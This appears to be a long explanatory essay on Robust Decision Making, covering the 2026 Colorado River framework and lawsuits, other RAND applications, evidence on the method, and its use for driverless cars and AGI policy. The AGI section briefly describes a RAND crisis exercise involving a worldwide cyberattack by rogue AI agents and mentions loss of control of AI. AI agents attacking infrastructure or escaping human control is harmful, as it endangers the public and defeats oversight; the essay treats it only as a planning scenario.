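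| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 19% |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 12.5 | 11.1 or 9.7 | 35% |
| Representative Preferred | 3.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 81% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 94% |

The Supply Driven plan has two figures for Lake Mead because Reclamation tested two ways of sharing the plan's cuts. No Action means returning to roughly the rules in force before 2007. Every ten-year period since 1906 has been dry enough for No Action to fail at Lake Powell. Seven of the 26 ten-year periods ending between 2000 and 2025 fell below the Supply Driven cut-off.

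The table also shows why the parties needed more than one measure. Judged by the flow cut-off, Supply Driven is the weakest of the five action plans at Lake Powell, and the final review calls it the most vulnerable. Judged by the share of futures, Basic Coordination is clearly weaker than Supply Driven. The two columns cover slightly different periods, which may explain some of the difference.

Elsewhere, the final review handles the problem of counting futures better by sorting them by average flow before comparing plans. In the driest group, where the river averages less than 10 maf, Lake Powell stayed above 3,500 feet in 87 per cent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72 per cent under Enhanced Coordination, 62 per cent under Representative Preferred, 35 per cent under Supply Driven and 20 per cent under Basic Coordination. Readers can judge for themselves how likely such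 a dry decade is. Even the three most protective plans left Lake Mead below 975 feet in about half the months or more.

### A plan with the details left out

The biggest change from the draft was the addition of a preferred plan. The seven states had spent years trying to agree and had missed their deadlines. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the Lower Basin states offered new cuts but the Upper Basin states did not. The Upper Basin argued that poor snowmelt already cuts its supply, while the law still requires it to send a fixed amount downstream.

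Reclamation's Preferred Alternative is a ten-year framework that fixes some limits, such as Lower Basin cuts of at most 3.0 maf a year and releases from Lake Powell of between 5 and 12 maf. Within those limits, the government will write new operating rules about every two years until 2036, and will give priority to any agreement the states reach.

This resembles an adaptive strategy, with the lakes' projected levels as signposts. But the trigger mostly leads to consultation about further action, which the framework requires if Lake Powell is heading below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000. The simulated manager in the Basin Study instead went straight on to the next project. Reclamation could not simulate a consultation, so it tested a stand-in, Representative Preferred, with specific rules that fit the limits. The 58 per cent in the table is therefore the result for the stand-in, and the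 rules that officials write for 2029 or 2033 may do better or worse.

The robustness scores did not determine which plan the Bureau of Reclamation preferred. The two plans that the web tool had helped to shape protected Lake Powell much better than the preferred plan, but they imposed larger cuts on average. The Bureau judged that its preferred plan balanced protecting the lakes against the harm to water users.

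The final review also reintroduces likelihood, describing the preferred plan as reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable in its first ten years because no decade on record has been as dry as the plan's cut-off of 10.1 maf. This forecast relies on the historical record, even though the review adopted its method because that record was no longer a good guide. The same passage estimates that 2017 to 2026 will average about 11.5 maf and become the driest ten years on record. The cut-off is about 14 per cent below the previous ten-year low and 12 per cent below the new one.

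### The decision and the lawsuits

On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department signed the Record of Decision, which adopted the framework, and issued rules for 2027 and 2028. According to The National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, the rules aim to hold Lake Powell at 3,510 feet or higher and limit the Lower Basin to 6.25 million acre-feet a year, 1.25 million less than its normal share. Arizona loses 27.1 per cent of its allocation, Nevada 16.7 per cent and California 10 per cent. The three states must also save and store another 700,000 acre-feet, over the same two years according to Colorado Politics' *Nevada sues Trump administration over Colorado River cuts* (2026).

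The cuts look smaller when compared with recent use. The Lower Basin used about 6.5 maf a year from 2020 to 2024, only about 0.25 maf more than the new limit. Nevada may still take 250,000 acre-feet, more than the 212,400 it used in 2024 (KUNC, *Nevada sues federal government over Lower Basin water cuts*, 2026).

Nevada sued three days later anyway. It objects mainly to what the framework allows after 2028, when a two-year deal between the Lower Basin states runs out. Nevada says it could lose 71 per cent of its allocation in the worst case. Grist's *Nevada preached peace on the Colorado River* notes that experts regard this as Nevada's interpretation of the plan, and that such a cut would require both falling reservoirs and a failure by the three states to renew their deal. John Entsminger, the state's negotiator, told Riquelmy in *Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan* that the states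 had not shaken hands on ten years of forced reductions.

The 1,200 futures explored the X in the XLRM table, the uncertainties outside anyone's control. The complaints reported in the press are about the measures (M) and the levers (L). On the measures, Nevada says the review looked at farming and river recreation but left out the effect of deep cuts on southern Nevada's $180 billion economy. On the levers, it says the government passed over the Lower Basin's own proposal.

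The set of policy levers had a larger gap. Under the plans in the final review, the Upper Basin would contribute at most 0.35 maf a year through conservation, while the Lower Basin and Mexico could lose up to 4.0 maf. Reclamation does not have the same authority to impose cuts upstream, as Colorado Politics points out, so the difference had a legal basis. But the review did not include a plan with mandatory cuts in all seven states, which Nevada and Arizona want, so its simulations could not show whether such a plan would be more robust.

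The parties do agree that the river has shrunk and that someone has to use less. The Lower Basin states volunteered cuts, and the Upper Colorado River Commission welcomed rules that follow the available supply. The analysis supports both positions, but the low level of two lakes, at about a quarter of capacity, may have influenced the parties more than any simulation did.

Arizona filed to join Nevada's suit in October. The suit does not ask for an immediate pause, so the new rules are likely to stay in force for now, according to a lawyer who advised Phoenix on water (KJZZ, *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada*, 2026). The agency that runs the Central Arizona Project, the canal to Phoenix and Tucson, followed later that month. Its manager, Brenda Burman, said that the Upper Basin had for the first time delivered less than the 82.5 million acre-feet it owes over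 ten years (Arizona Daily Star, *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts*). Upper Basin officials answer that the compact forbids them to deplete the river and that the weather caused the depletion.

This dispute is about a performance threshold. The Basin Study had used 7.5 maf a year, or 75 maf over ten years. Burman's figure is 7.5 maf higher, and the difference equals half of Mexico's treaty water for the period. The final review calculated the ten-year flow past the compact's measuring point, and these are the median results in maf.

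| Plan | Average-flow futures | Futures with the river below 10 maf a year |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Driven | 83.4 | 74.9 |
| No Action | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Basic Coordination | 80.6 | 76.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 80.6 | 72.4 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 78.9 | 70.6 |

Only the Supply Driven plan meets a threshold of 82.5 in average futures, and no plan meets it in the driest ones. Every plan meets a threshold of 75 in average futures, and two still meet it in the driest. The two plans that protect Lake Powell best send the least water downstream in the driest futures, because they protect the lake partly by holding water back. Only a court or a new agreement can decide which threshold applies, or whether missing it in a drought counts as a breach.

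The case had not reached that question by early December 2026. The federal government's response was due by 10 December, and Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026) reported in November that the Upper Basin states had not decided whether to intervene. Chris Brown, a water lawyer in the Wyoming attorney general's office, told Wyoming legislators that disputes over the compact belong in the US Supreme Court, not a district court in Nevada. On 3 December, *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules over dangers to threatened Grand Canyon* (Heath, 2026) reported a second suit, which accuses the agencies of breaking the Endangered Species Act when they approved the new rules.

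## Other uses, and the evidence that the method improves decisions

Few RDM studies have been as close to a decision as the one on the Colorado River, where a federal agency with a legal deadline ran the analysis and then wrote the rules. Some of the rest had a client with a choice to make. Others were demonstrations, in which researchers applied the method to a real problem to show how it could be done.

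### Who pays after a terrorist attack

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, which threatened the economies of places such as Manhattan. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer cover against attacks of all sizes and promised them government compensation for losses from very large ones. When Congress debated renewing the act in 2007, a central question was whether it saved or cost taxpayers money.

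RAND built a model of the costs to taxpayers, insurers and property owners, and ran it over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. One input was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay for after an attack. The analysts could not predict this share, so they varied it from 0 to 100 per cent. Lempert and colleagues explain in their 2013 brief that the futures in which the act saved money differed from the rest mainly in this share and in the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001.

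A made-up example shows why the share matters. Suppose an attack destroys $60 billion of property. Without the act, owners would have insured $20 billion of it, leaving $40 billion uninsured. With the act, they would have insured $45 billion, leaving $15 billion uninsured, and taxpayers would reimburse the insurers $3 billion.

| Share of uninsured losses Congress pays | Taxpayer cost with the act, $ billion | Taxpayer cost without it, $ billion |
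|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 10 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 20 |
| 100% | 18 | 40 |

In this case, the act saves taxpayers money if Congress would otherwise pay more than 12 per cent of uninsured losses. If taxpayers had to reimburse insurers $15 billion instead of $3 billion, the break-even share would be 60 per cent. This is presumably why the likelihood of very large attacks also mattered.

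The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, as in the first row of the table. RAND reached the opposite conclusion over a wide range of assumptions, and Congress renewed the act. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. It may have, though Congress also had other reasons to renew an act that kept insurance available in Manhattan. The important step was to treat the amount a future Congress would pay the uninsured as uncertain. After that, a four-row table would have shown most of the problem, and the thousands of runs mainly showed that the other 15 inputs mattered less.

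### Lima, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City

SEDAPAL, the water utility of Lima, Peru, had a master plan of large investments but no agreed forecast of climate or demand. Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) worked with the utility on a World Bank study, *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*. They concluded that SEDAPAL could keep its supply reliable without every project in the plan, saving about 25 per cent of the investment, or more than $600 million. It could also postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about the climate and demand. The saving is the researchers' estimate, not a figure from the utility's accounts.

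Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next scheduled upgrade or wait. They first looked for the conditions under which strengthening would pass a cost-benefit test, then used the scientific evidence to judge whether those conditions were likely enough. They found that early strengthening merited serious consideration at only one of the four facilities they examined. Sriver and colleagues (2018) later compared RDM with a full probabilistic analysis of the same choice. The two methods led to similar investment recommendations but gave decision makers different information.

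Lempert, Kalra and colleagues (2013) studied a canal district in Ho Chi Minh City, where new flood defences were nearly finished. They found that the defences might reduce risk under the best estimates of future conditions but not under many other plausible ones. They also found that measures such as adapting buildings or moving people out of the highest-risk areas could help. They presented the study as a demonstration of how RDM could help the city.

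At the Port of Los Angeles, RDM and conventional analysis led to the same conclusion, so any benefit from RDM must have come from how people understood the choice. In the debate over the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the two approaches disagreed because the conventional analysts had held constant the input that mattered most.

### Two demonstrations

The Green Climate Fund, an international institution, invests in the shift from fossil fuels to cleaner energy. In his doctoral dissertation, Molina-Perez (2016) looked for the conditions under which the fund's investments, together with carbon taxes and subsidies, could keep warming below 2 degrees Celsius and stabilise emissions by the end of the century. He combined 12 climate projections with a Latin hypercube sample of 300 sets of values for seven technology inputs, which gave 3,600 futures. He tested seven policies and a baseline of no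 further action in each future. Advanced and emerging countries acted separately under some policies and cooperated on taxes and subsidies under others.

Besides using PRIM to find the failures, Molina-Perez divided five of the inputs into two or three levels each, giving 72 cells, and mapped how often a policy met the temperature target in each cell. Such a map can show failure regions of any shape, but here each cell holds only about 50 futures on average, so the success rates are rough.

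No policy did best everywhere. The results depended most on how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels and how strongly the climate responds to emissions. In most cells where clean technology spread slowly to emerging countries, no policy could meet both the temperature target and a 10 per cent limit on costs. Molina-Perez therefore proposed a sequence for futures in which clean energy is a poor substitute for fossil fuels. Each region starts with its own carbon tax, and the countries add cooperation through the fund if clean energy research succeeds but its results spread slowly. One of his signposts is the climate's sensitivity to emissions, which scientists have argued about for decades, so governments may learn its value too late for it to serve as a trigger. He acknowledged that the 10 per cent limit was arbitrary.

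Military planners have a similar problem when they buy weapons years before they know which war they will fight. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the mix of air-launched munitions and found a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. The study brought the method back to the field in which Bankes and Hodges had criticised RAND's combat models. It was also a demonstration, intended to show defence planners what RDM could do.

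### How much of the literature is demonstration

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, reviewed infrastructure studies published between 2010 and early 2020 that used RDM or a related method. Of the 37 cases they found, about three-quarters concerned water and 19 used RDM or its many-objective version. About 80 per cent of the 37 were demonstrations, experiments or exploratory research. The other seven or so had been implemented or done for a designated decision maker.

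The count may somewhat understate the methods' influence. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not check whether the demonstrations influenced later decisions, and some may have. They searched only in English, although these methods are common in the Netherlands. They also found that none of the cases took account of how an organisation's goals and culture limit what it will do, so some plans that performed well in simulations may be ones that nobody would carry out.

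Five years later, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, still describe practical uptake as limited. They attribute this partly to scattered guidance. They compiled a catalogue of 28 guides, games and other resources and 16 software tools, asking for entries through the mailing list of the field's society, which has more than 1,400 members, and adding some of their own. Only five of the resources gave in-depth technical guidance. Nineteen covered Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways and nine covered RDM.

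A better catalogue will help people who already want to use these methods. Planners may also be holding back because they have seen no evidence that the results justify the effort.

### Experiments with scenarios and forecasts

Very little experimental evidence existed before 2015 even on conventional scenario planning. Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) tested whether scenarios change people's confidence in their judgements, and reached opposite conclusions. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and that participants rated their decisions more highly. All three experiments used students.

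The experiment closest to RDM is by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that balanced economic and environmental aims. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the set-up in a talk summarised in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two computer dashboards, which presented the future either as scenarios without concrete likelihoods or as forecasts with them. Participants could explore 18 of the 79 possible policy combinations, all with relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of the 18 to perform well over a wide range of futures.

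Both groups explored the options similarly, and equal numbers found strategies with high expected value. But the people given scenarios chose one of the five robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The people given forecasts were more likely to agree that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it.

This is good evidence that the display changes the choice. Whether it improves the choice depends on how much weight the worst futures deserve. Someone who trusted the likelihoods and cared only about the average would see no gain, since both groups did equally well on expected value. The researchers could calculate expected value only because they had assigned probabilities, and the parties to a deeply uncertain decision cannot agree on those.

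According to *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' record of the project, the researchers also expected scenarios to help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The experiment did not confirm this. Participants chose from options the researchers had prepared, and the scenario group explored them no differently from the other participants. The result therefore supports RDM's use of scenarios to compare strategies more than its use of them to invent new ones.

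Parker also warned that a vivid scenario can seem more probable than it is. People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone, though it can't be. Scenario discovery is particularly prone to this problem because a PRIM box is a combination of conditions. Adding a limit on the plant's output to the first town's "crowded and dry" box makes the story more detailed, and perhaps more believable to the board, but the box then covers fewer futures.

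People brainstorming together tend to produce fewer ideas than the same people working alone, because they cannot think up their own suggestions while discussing someone else's. Parker suggested that participants write down their ideas separately before the discussion, which RDM workshops could easily do.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested the output of scenario discovery in two experiments and a set of interviews with experts. In the experiments, people preferred scenarios that the researchers had made simpler and more accurate by rotating the inputs, as PCA-PRIM does, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. The town's gap between demand and river yield would meet that condition, since both are quantities of water.

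The experts in the interviews found scenarios written by people easier to understand and more useful at the start, for deciding what to study. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices. Surveys at the Inland Empire workshops had similar results. The interviews and surveys recorded what people liked, which doesn't show whether the scenarios helped them make better choices.

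### What nobody has tested

No experiment has compared a full RDM study with a cheaper way of reaching the same decision, and one would be hard to organise. Parker pointed out that few people make decisions of this kind, that their time is expensive, and that the tasks are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. A small trial could also be inconclusive. Suppose five of ten water utilities were chosen by lot to get an RDM study while the other five planned as usual, and researchers later judged four of the five RDM plans sound but only one of the others. If RDM made no difference, the draw alone would still produce a gap at least that large in RDM's favour about one time in ten.

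Independent evaluators are also scarce. Lempert, who helped create RDM, co-authored both the fishery experiment and the 2015 evaluation, and RAND staff wrote the accounts of influence in the Inland Empire and in Congress. Even in good faith, developers naturally test for the strengths they built in. Researchers outside RAND have noted a wider shortage of evidence on scenario and foresight methods. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* mentions a shortage of research on scenarios and warns that even well-made ones can fail to affect policy, for example when they lack the support of the people involved. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) argues for testing such tools experimentally. In November 2025, *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* stated that the methods' suitability for complex problems had not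 been systematically assessed. It compares a set of them on a stylised case, which can show what each method can represent but not whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

The most telling gap is the lack of follow-up. An evaluator could return to a study after ten or fifteen years and check whether the discovered conditions had come about, whether the strategy had then failed, and whether it had failed under conditions the study had not flagged. *A history of futures* (Haasnoot and Middelkoop, 2012) comes nearest to this, reviewing six decades of scenarios in Dutch water policy. It concludes that moving from predicting to exploring made robust decisions more possible, and that policymakers learned from the scenarios but had not yet made full use of them. However, it assesses a whole tradition, most of it older than RDM, and does not test particular failure conditions.

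These studies are hard to check against later events, even in principle. If a study persuades its client to change the plan, the original plan never faces the conditions that were supposed to break it. On the Colorado, the drought that the 2012 study warned about did arrive, but the states had agreed to further cuts by then, so lake levels do not show what would have happened under the old rules. Each study can also be checked against only one future, so an evaluator would need dozens of studies to learn much from real outcomes about how often boxes like these are right.

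### Judging a decision by its process

RDM practitioners answer much of this by arguing that a good decision can turn out badly, so decisions should be judged by how people made them. For example, the board member who put the chance of a crowded and dry 2050 at 10 per cent was, by her own estimate, buying $10 million worth of land and permits that the town had a 90 per cent chance of never using. Buying them was still right, but an evaluator who looked only at results would usually mark it as waste. Lempert similarly says that RDM is meant to produce better decisions rather than better predictions, through a process in which the parties learn and build agreement.

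The reply is right that one failed plan does not discredit RDM and one successful plan does not vindicate it. But researchers should still gather evidence, because they can measure the process as well as the results. They can check whether people considered more options, whether opponents could state each other's reasons, and whether the board was still following its trigger ten years later. The fishery experiment provides this kind of evidence. Over many decisions, a better process should also lead to better results on average, or there is little point in paying for it.

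Any test of RDM also needs a baseline. In the Inland Empire, four conventional scenarios had already given the agency much of what it needed. A utility deciding whether to hire RDM analysts should ask what they would add to conventional scenarios like these, and at present it would have to rely on the analysts for an answer.

### What a study costs

Computing used to take a large share of a study's resources. The simulations for the Colorado Basin Study ran on two computer clusters for many months. At a workshop in late 2014, attended by some of the study's planners, RAND and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran the equivalent simulations on a high-performance computer over lunch. Cloud services have since made it easier to rent the computing power for large ensembles.

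Software is not the main obstacle either. Schlumberger and colleagues found that none of the 16 tools in their catalogue needs advanced programming skills, although very large problems are still hard to analyse with them.

People's time is harder to save. The 2026 review of the Colorado rules took between 51 and 102 expert meetings for the measures alone. An agency also needs a simulation of its own system, and a utility without one must pay for it before testing any futures. Guidance is weakest at the early framing step. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) points out that RDM and related methods specify what this step must produce but give little help in producing it efficiently, and explores whether generative AI could speed it up.

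Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that specialists have mostly carried out such studies on behalf of decision makers because of these demands on staff and attention. This is a problem for a method built around discussion, and a bigger one for adaptive strategies, because a town that reviews its plan every five years will want to rerun the analysis each time and cannot do so if the consultants kept the model.

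So far the users have mostly been large organisations or places with a large sponsor, such as the World Bank in Lima. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, which recommends these methods as best practice, consists of ten large US utilities. The benefit of a study grows with the size of the decision, but much of its cost does not. In the invented town, permits with a trigger cost $35 million less on average than the plant alone, even if the chance of a crowded and dry 2050 was only 10 per cent. A study costing $1 million would have paid for itself many times over. For a village making the same choice at a hundredth of the scale, the saving would be $350,000, which is less than the cost of the study.

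The researchers in Ho Chi Minh City suggested that developing countries at least use whatever models and data exist to test a plan under a wide range of conditions, and save the full analysis for cases where it can add something. That minimum would suit the village too. The town needed no software for its 18 futures, and the village could work through a similar list in an afternoon.

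## What has been tried on AI

Searches have turned up no published RDM or scenario-discovery study of advanced AI. The nearest completed work is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who had both worked on the study of Lima's water plan. It compares allowing the cars to be sold to the public once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

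### When to let driverless cars on the road

For the comparison, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built an exploratory model that works out how many people would die on the roads each year with and without driverless cars. The uncertain inputs are:

- how much people would drive if there were no driverless cars;
- how the safety of ordinary cars changes;
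- when driverless cars arrive, and how quickly and widely they spread;
- whether they lead people to travel more;
- how safe they are at first and later on;
- whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing the cars early with waiting, across 500 futures. Early release saved more lives in the near term in most futures and in the long term in all of them. In one example, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90 per cent safer by 2035 and cover 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040, buyers adopt them faster and they cover 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

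A hand calculation shows where the gap comes from. The lives saved in a year roughly equal the deaths expected without driverless cars, times the share of miles those cars travel, times the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile. The table uses 37,000 deaths a year, about the American figure for 2016, and assumes that adoption and safety rise linearly and that every driverless car gets the latest software.

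| Assumption about progress | Lives saved by 2070, release at 10% safer | Lives saved by 2070, wait for 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become 90% safer by 2035 if released early, by 2040 if not | 777,000 | 400,000 |
| Cars become 90% safer by 2025 either way | 797,000 | 799,000 |

The first row has smaller totals than RAND's example, probably because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio between the policies is almost the same. Only about 7 per cent of the lives saved by early release are saved in the first fifteen years. The rest are saved later, because the cars are already common by the time they are very safe.

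The second row shows that the two policies tie if the cars improve quickly without being widely used, so someone would have to believe this to choose waiting. Kalra and Groves also found in their own runs that waiting at best matched early release, and only when safety improved rapidly without wide deployment. They thought this implausible because the software learns from miles driven.

The report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), found that early release did better in the short term in "nearly all conditions". One possible exception is extra travel. If a car is 10 per cent safer per mile but its owner travels more than about 11 per cent further because the journey is less tiring, the owner's travel causes more deaths than before.

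### What the model left out

The most serious omission, which Kalra herself raised, is a public backlash. A crash caused by even a fairly safe driverless car could provoke one that stops the industry, and the inputs leave this out. Taking RAND's example, suppose a backlash would cancel all the benefits of early release up to 2070, and waiting would prevent it. Early release then saves more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash is below 47 per cent (520,000 divided by 1.1 million). Kalra and Groves recommended a standard somewhere between slightly better than a human and nearly perfect. That is sensible advice, but it came from their judgement about public opinion, since the lowest standard they tested had done best in every long-term comparison.

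The choice of levers was also narrow. Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promises of lives saved by self-driving cars have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. The RAND model treats improvements to ordinary cars as an X, an uncertainty outside the policymaker's control, although a government can require better brakes or set lower speed limits. Treating these measures as an L, a lever, could have shown whether the same lives could be saved sooner by other means.

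Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. RAND also published the model as an online tool, so sceptics could test less favourable assumptions.

The study is now out of date. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and by 2026 the driverless cars on American roads were mostly company-run taxis in a limited number of cities. The human baseline has also risen. According to *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 42,514 people died on American roads in 2022, nearly 30 per cent more than in 2014. Using that figure in the table would raise every total by 15 per cent and leave the comparison unchanged.

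*How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Koopman, reports that the industry now claims its vehicles have fewer severe crashes than human drivers. If the claim is right, small company fleets may have improved well past the 10 per cent mark without mass ownership, partly meeting the condition that Kalra and Groves considered implausible. This would not show that waiting was right, because those fleets improved while driving on public roads. Koopman thinks a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for calling the cars safe enough.

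Kalra also pointed out in 2017 that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. This is a bigger problem for the lenient policy than for the strict one. About three people die for every 250 million miles that Americans drive. If a driverless fleet covered that distance without a death, that would show with about 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than the human average, and a fleet that was 90 per cent safer would have a good chance of passing that test. Showing that a fleet is 10 per cent safer would take more than 30 billion miles, during which several hundred people would die. Regulators therefore can't tell before release whether cars meet the winning policy's condition, at least if they rely on deaths alone. Counting less severe crashes would give an answer sooner, because they are more common.

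Even so, the question suited the method. The parties could agree to count deaths, and the model was a few lines of arithmetic based on a century of road statistics. If a regulator released the cars too early, people would die, but the regulator could still correct the mistake by withdrawing permission. None of these conditions clearly holds for advanced AI, where people disagree even about what a failure would look like.

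### RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence

RAND has done a good deal of work since 2025 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. It has mostly used methods other than RDM. One of them is the "Day After AGI" exercise, in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis and recommend a response to the president.

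Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a crisis called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support after crossing a threshold it claimed was AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency crisis, a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

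The ten runs covered only two futures. Each run put a new group of people into the same crisis, whereas an RDM analyst holds the strategy fixed and changes the future. The exercises can show how officials might disagree, but not how often a given response would fail, and nobody searched the results by computer for failure conditions.

They did produce much of what an analyst needs for the framing step. In Two Moonshots, recommendations depended on three beliefs:

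- whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage;
- how much time was left to act;
- whether falling behind China was a greater danger than the technology itself.

Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. These beliefs could fill the X column of an XLRM table, though the third is also a disagreement about values, so it belongs partly under M.

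In Robot Insurgency, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. They also wanted tougher infrastructure, which is a natural candidate for a robust strategy because it would help regardless of who attacked. But the exercises included no estimate of what it would cost or which attacks would still succeed.

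### Strategies argued from a few cases

Two more RAND papers recommend resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

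"Whatever course it takes" is a claim of robustness, and Frelinger and Mueller support it with argument and historical analogy, not with a set of computed futures. Assumption-Based Planning would be a quick way to start testing it. The strategy seems to rest on the assumption that a country can absorb the shock of a rival's breakthrough and recover. That assumption would fail if the first country to reach AGI could disarm the others within weeks. The participants in Two Moonshots were divided over this same uncertainty.

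Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience. He expects accidents with AI to become routine, so a country's success will depend on the benefits left after it has paid for the damage. He describes four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. He illustrates the middle two by comparing the country that wins the race to advanced AI with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower. In both, the runner-up eventually comes out ahead despite the winner's head start.

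Jackson calls the illustration notional. A few lines are enough to turn it into a small exploratory model. In the table, both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts five years after the leader.

| Winner's yearly costs from AI damage | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | Years before the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 905 |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | 72 |
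| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | ahead from the start |

With a 5 per cent cost advantage, the runner-up overtakes within 20 years only if the damage from AI is at least 87 per cent of its benefits. With a 25 per cent advantage, the threshold drops to 57 per cent. Jackson's conclusion that modest advantages could be decisive is correct for the two futures he illustrates, but he does not quantify how large the damage must be, though he acknowledges that resilience matters less when the costs are small. A policymaker who expects AI damage to stay at a tenth of the benefits should not pay much for a 5 per cent advantage, at least for this reason.

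*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to model rivalry between the United States and China. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike to the model makes the rivalry worse, but adding risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, can create conditions for cooperation.

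Invented payoffs illustrate this last step. If both countries cooperate, each gets 3, and if both sabotage, each gets 1. A country that sabotages alone gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each country's sabotage also adds a shared risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

- Against a cooperative rival, sabotage brings 5 − c and cooperation brings 3, so sabotage pays if c is below 2.
- Against a rival who sabotages, sabotage brings 1 − 2c and cooperation brings −c, so sabotage pays if c is below 1.

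Both countries therefore sabotage when c is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 2. When c is between 1 and 2, one sabotages and the other tolerates it. Root solves each game for the most likely moves. An RDM analyst could use the games as a good starting model, but would vary all the payoffs and look for the conditions under which a policy such as a non-proliferation treaty fails. Even then, the two governments may hold different beliefs about c, and each would act on its own belief.

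In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert makes a general case for using such methods in times of rapid change. He argues that experts can lose the public's trust if they offer predictions when everyone is sure to be surprised. His argument is about social transformation in general and is not a study of AI.

### Proposals to use exploratory modelling in AI governance

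Supporters of these methods have published proposals online for applying them to AI. One proposal would begin with an agent-based model, the type that Robalino and Lempert used for climate policy, with governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users as the agents. The policy levers might include transparency rules and funding for safety research. The proposal would then search for good combinations of levers as many-objective RDM does, but using the futures where things go worst instead of a single expected future.

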